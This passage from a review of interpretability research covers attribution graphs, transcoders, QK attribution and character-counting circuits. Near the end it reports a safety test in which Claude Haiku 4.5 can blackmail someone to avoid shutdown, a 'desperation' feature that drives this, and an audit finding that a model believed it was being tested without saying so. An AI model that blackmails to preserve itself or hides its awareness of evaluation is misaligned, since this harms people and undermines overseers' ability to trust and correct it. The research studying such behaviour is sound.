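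Constrained patching is poorly suited to catching this error because a graph that has collapsed two steps into one contains mostly direct edges, which pass almost automatically. Lange and colleagues recommend instead stopping the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote. If the one-step graph were right, the network would still produce the answer, but the toy network no longer does.

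The evidence is weaker for real language models. In GPT-2 Small, the team's CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers throughout. The team also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B as it recited the MIT software licence and predicted the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT graph had no such features and suggested that the model was just looking up a memorised text. Lange and colleagues accept that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the CLT could be right and the per-layer transcoders could have added steps that don't exist.

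One reader of the work asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives wrong answers, arguing that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two circuits can multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every input. The reader's standard may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast a model's behaviour. But people use attribution graphs to find out how a model reached its answer, and for that purpose a missing step is an error even if the output is right.

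Anthropic's researchers have published a similar warning about transcoders in general. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability journal, uses the example of a network that calculates absolute values with two neurons per number, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If the training data contain the point (3, −2, 5) many times, the network uses three active neurons to turn it into (3, 2, 5). A transcoder can do the same with one feature that recognises this point, and the sparsity penalty favours that solution. Per-layer transcoders are therefore not a safe standard for judging CLTs. The neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the original model's neurons instead of a trained substitute.

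Lindsey and colleagues raise a related concern about addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show lookup features for particular combinations of numbers. Transcoder training rewards accurate reconstruction but not preserving geometry, so it can break a smooth structure into separate pieces. The graph for 36+59 may correctly show which information the model combines but miss the general method behind it.

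### A later test with edited facts

Most later work uses the graphs without testing them, but Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, both use and test them. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with 426,000 features. They changed one stored fact by slightly adjusting the model's weights, which could, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then compared graphs from before and after the edit to find the features involved in that fact.

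A CLT can stop fitting a model after a very small change to the weights, but only on the topic that changed. Across 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning the CLT on general text from the edited model did not restore the score.

Friedman and Song also patched the selected features in the unedited model and compared them with equally large sets chosen at random or by influence in the graph, a control that the original case studies lacked. Single features rarely changed the answer. Over 24 edits, patching the top 5% of their selection raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the features with the most influence. The two sets did about equally well at suppressing the old answer, lowering its logit by 42.4 and 41.3. In a stricter version, they limited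 their selection to features whose activation had changed more after the edit than 99% of features did on prompts about neighbouring facts. The most influential features then suppressed the old answer more, lowering its logit by 35.3 compared with 24.8. These results support influence as a guide to which features matter for the answer a model gives, although Friedman and Song chose the patch strength and last layer that worked best for each set.

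## What a graph leaves out, and the later work on attention

An attribution graph can pass an intervention test and still omit the step a reader most wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues describe several such gaps and demonstrate each with a prompt. Error nodes are visible in the graph, but users can find some of the other gaps only by comparing prompts.

### Errors, inactive features and over-specific features

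In one example, Haiku refuses a request for malware written with jumbled letters and random capitals. The graph contains refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes. These have no inputs, so every path back from the refusal soon stops, and the graph can't show how Haiku recognised the request. The CLT probably reconstructs such text badly because its training data contained little like it. Users can recognise this problem when the strongest paths end in error nodes instead of words from the prompt. Such paths also lower the replacement score.

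Inactive features are harder to notice because the graph shows only active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for well-known people suppress them. This suppression is an important part of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Users who already suspect a particular inactive feature can add it to a graph, but there are tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on.

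Averaging over many texts doesn't solve this problem. The measure that Kauvar and two colleagues later used to find downstream connections excludes pairs of features that are never active together, so it would miss any case where one feature always switches another off.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features from larger CLTs tended to be narrower. In a related problem, called feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some cases it should cover because a narrower feature represents them instead. For example, a feature for US cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles.

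Users can't tell from a single graph that a feature is too narrow, so they need to trace several prompts with the same answer. Merging similar features into supernodes makes one graph easier to read, but the next prompt may activate different members of the group, so it's hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same. A smaller CLT would have more general features but would leave more of the computation in error nodes.

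### Frozen attention

The graph also holds attention patterns fixed. It shows what the heads copied from one position to another through their OV circuits, but not why they attended to the position they copied from, which depends on their QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues found that this makes the graph "essentially useless" for many prompts.

One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model copied the name, but not how it chose that word over all the others. Researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, more fully in much smaller models, where an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it.

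In another example, Haiku has to say whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens of option B but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. A strong direct edge from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output is a good sign that the important computation happened in attention.

### Breaking down an attention score

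In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues, including Kauvar, extended the graphs to cover this step. To decide where to attend, a head gives every available position a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If x_q is the residual stream at the current position (the query) and x_k the stream at the position under consideration (the key), the score is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

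where W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. An SAE rewrites each stream vector as a sum of features, a bias b and a reconstruction error e:

x_q = Σ_i a_i^q v_i + b + e_q and x_k = Σ_j a_j^k v_j + b + e_k.

Here a is a feature's activation and v its decoder vector. Multiplying out gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i^q a_j^k (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)
+ Σ_i a_i^q v_iᵀ W_QK (b + e_k)
+ Σ_j a_j^k (b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK v_j
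+ (b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK (b + e_k).

The first line contains one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. The second and third lines pair the features on one side with the bias and error on the other, and the last line contains no features. A large term between the query's bias and a key feature means the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current word is. The terms in this breakdown, called QK attribution, add up exactly to the score, and researchers read them in order of size. The list can be long, since 100 active features on each side make 10,000 feature pairs.

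Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t),

where O_h V_h is the matrix of the head's OV circuit. The loading is large if the head attends strongly to the source and what it copies matches the target. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and from information that stays in the residual stream.

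The formula works only if a single attention layer lies between the two features. Transcoder features are often many layers apart, and the number of possible routes between them multiplies with each layer. In a hypothetical model with 16 heads per layer, a route can pass through any one of the heads at each layer or bypass them all. Across five layers this gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes, not counting the different token positions each could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

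Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that every edge joins adjacent layers. They had also tried sparse replacements for the attention layers and SAEs on the attention outputs, but reconstruction errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

The extended graphs explain attention better, but they give up the main advantage of transcoders, because the MLP layers are nonlinear again. Instead of a fixed weight between two features, the researchers use a gradient, which measures how a very small change in one feature affects the other on a particular prompt. For example, if two features contribute 3 and −4 to a neuron's input, the neuron stays at zero, and a very small change to either feature makes no difference. The gradient is therefore zero for both, even though the negative contribution is what keeps the neuron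 off.

### Tests on names, answer options and bananas

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name attend both to names in general and, more specifically, to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. These features are active on "Sally" because earlier heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to the name after it. In those earlier heads, "first name" features on the query side matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

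To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of their QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This test is more precise than suppressing a feature throughout the model, because it changes where the heads attend without directly changing what they would copy. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to alter so many heads because later ones compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

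In the multiple-choice example, the important heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They attend to this feature in general, and more strongly when query features indicate a multiple-choice question. The researchers weakened the feature on option B, and in two other versions of the experiment they also added it to option A or C. They report that the results supported this mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model marks 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

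In a later note, Anthropic applied the same method to 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all 129 correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement of harmful intent. QK attributions showed that "harm detection" features on the key side and "refusal" features on the query side together reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is stronger evidence than a single worked example, since one change corrected most of the errors across the set.

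The most surprising result in the July 2025 paper is about how Haiku decides whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features on "banana" that fed the answer were mostly generic and did not explain why they led to "Yes" for a yellow banana and "No" for a red one. The difference was in the attention heads that carried the information. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and "discordance heads" did so when it did not. Pairing yellow and banana features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, and pairing red and banana features did the opposite.

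The researchers then kept "yellow" in the prompt but strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer, though turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes. The same heads seemed to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23 by checking whether the numbers were five apart, again without clear signs that the model had first calculated the sum.

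The eigenvalues of W_QK, which don't depend on the learned features, provide further evidence. They were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that similar content on the query and key sides raises the attention score, as expected of a head that checks for a match.

### What QK attributions leave unexplained

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of all the other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 1, softmax gives "Sally" 88% of the attention. If the prompt also contains another name with a score of 3, Sally's share falls to 47%, although its score and every term in the breakdown stay the same. Researchers can inspect the other positions by hand, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the ones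 that mattered. Many models also adjust the query and key according to their positions, so position can affect the score without appearing as a feature.

A head may also do more than its role on one prompt suggests. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing heads across a wide range of text. None of the top examples for the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head appears to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for instance in sentiment classification or a dialogue between two speakers. The team's best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they had examined only a few examples and were not fully convinced.

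In another case, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", in a text about a trip to Zambia. QK attributions showed a Zambian feature on that word. An earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So the method can explain attention that makes no sense from the words alone. But the field still has no equivalent of a transcoder for attention layers, and researchers have to study heads that may each mix several behaviours.

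### Counting characters

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues applied the extended method to a more complex task: predicting when the next word won't fit on the current line of a text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it must estimate how many characters the current line contains and how wide the lines are. Neither this study nor the July 2025 paper specifies which experiments were Kauvar's.

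The attribution graph gave the researchers an outline of the algorithm. Features for the current character count and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the line's end. The distance features combine with features for the planned next word to predict either that word or a line break.

Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. The researchers also averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. The ten features mark points along this curve, and the two or three active at any time show where the current count falls between those points.

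A curve helps because a head can rotate it. In a simplified two-dimensional version, a count of i characters lies on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a line width of k lies at 2k degrees. A head that rotates the count by 10 degrees produces a score of cos(2(i + 5 − k)°), which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the score would keep growing with the count instead of peaking as the count nears the line width. The real curve uses more dimensions to separate neighbouring counts more sharply.

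QK attributions led the researchers to the heads that do this. The strongest key feature indicated that the previous line was 40–60 characters long, and the strongest query feature indicated that the current character count was 35–50. Several of these "boundary heads" work together with different offsets. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads' summed output could.

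To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count. The replacement changed where the model broke the line. Removing that part mainly affected predictions where the next token was a line break. They also used the mechanism to design a kind of visual illusion. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes, so the team inserted it into ordinary text of the same length. The heads attended to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

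From comparing the features with the curve, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a graph of discrete features can accurately describe a computation and still be needlessly complicated, because it breaks one continuous quantity into many pieces with many connections. They call this a "complexity tax". In this case, a single rotation replaces a table of interactions between count features and width features.

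This criticism is milder than the claim that transcoders learn the wrong steps, and the study also gives a reason to keep using features. The team first tried to understand the task without features and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked or where it stored them. The features showed them what to look for. To describe the geometry, the researchers then needed a known quantity they could vary at will, which is easy with a character count but much harder with something like the intention to refuse a request.

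T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly reproduced the findings on open models. It tested several model families on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks, and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. The GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7%, even though the largest of them is bigger than Pythia-410m. The stronger models had curves similar to Haiku's, but three dimensions usually contained most of the variance, and the clearest signal was in later layers. The study supports the finding that models represent the count on a curve. But it used only one line width and did not test interventions or boundary heads, so it doesn't show how models compare the count with different widths.

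### Attribution graphs at Anthropic in 2026

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Attribution graphs belong to that programme. Over the past year the team has instead given priority to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

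Some newer tools read a model's state without tracing how it arose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic published an improved version of it in October 2026.

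The May 2026 note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, published by Anthropic, still describes assembling features into attribution graphs as routine practice. They also apply their measure of downstream connections to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several similar "desperation" features, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

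Researchers at the company are also working on the foundations of the method. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use a single-layer transformer to study which connections between features matter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) question whether learned features are needed at all. They find that ordinary neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
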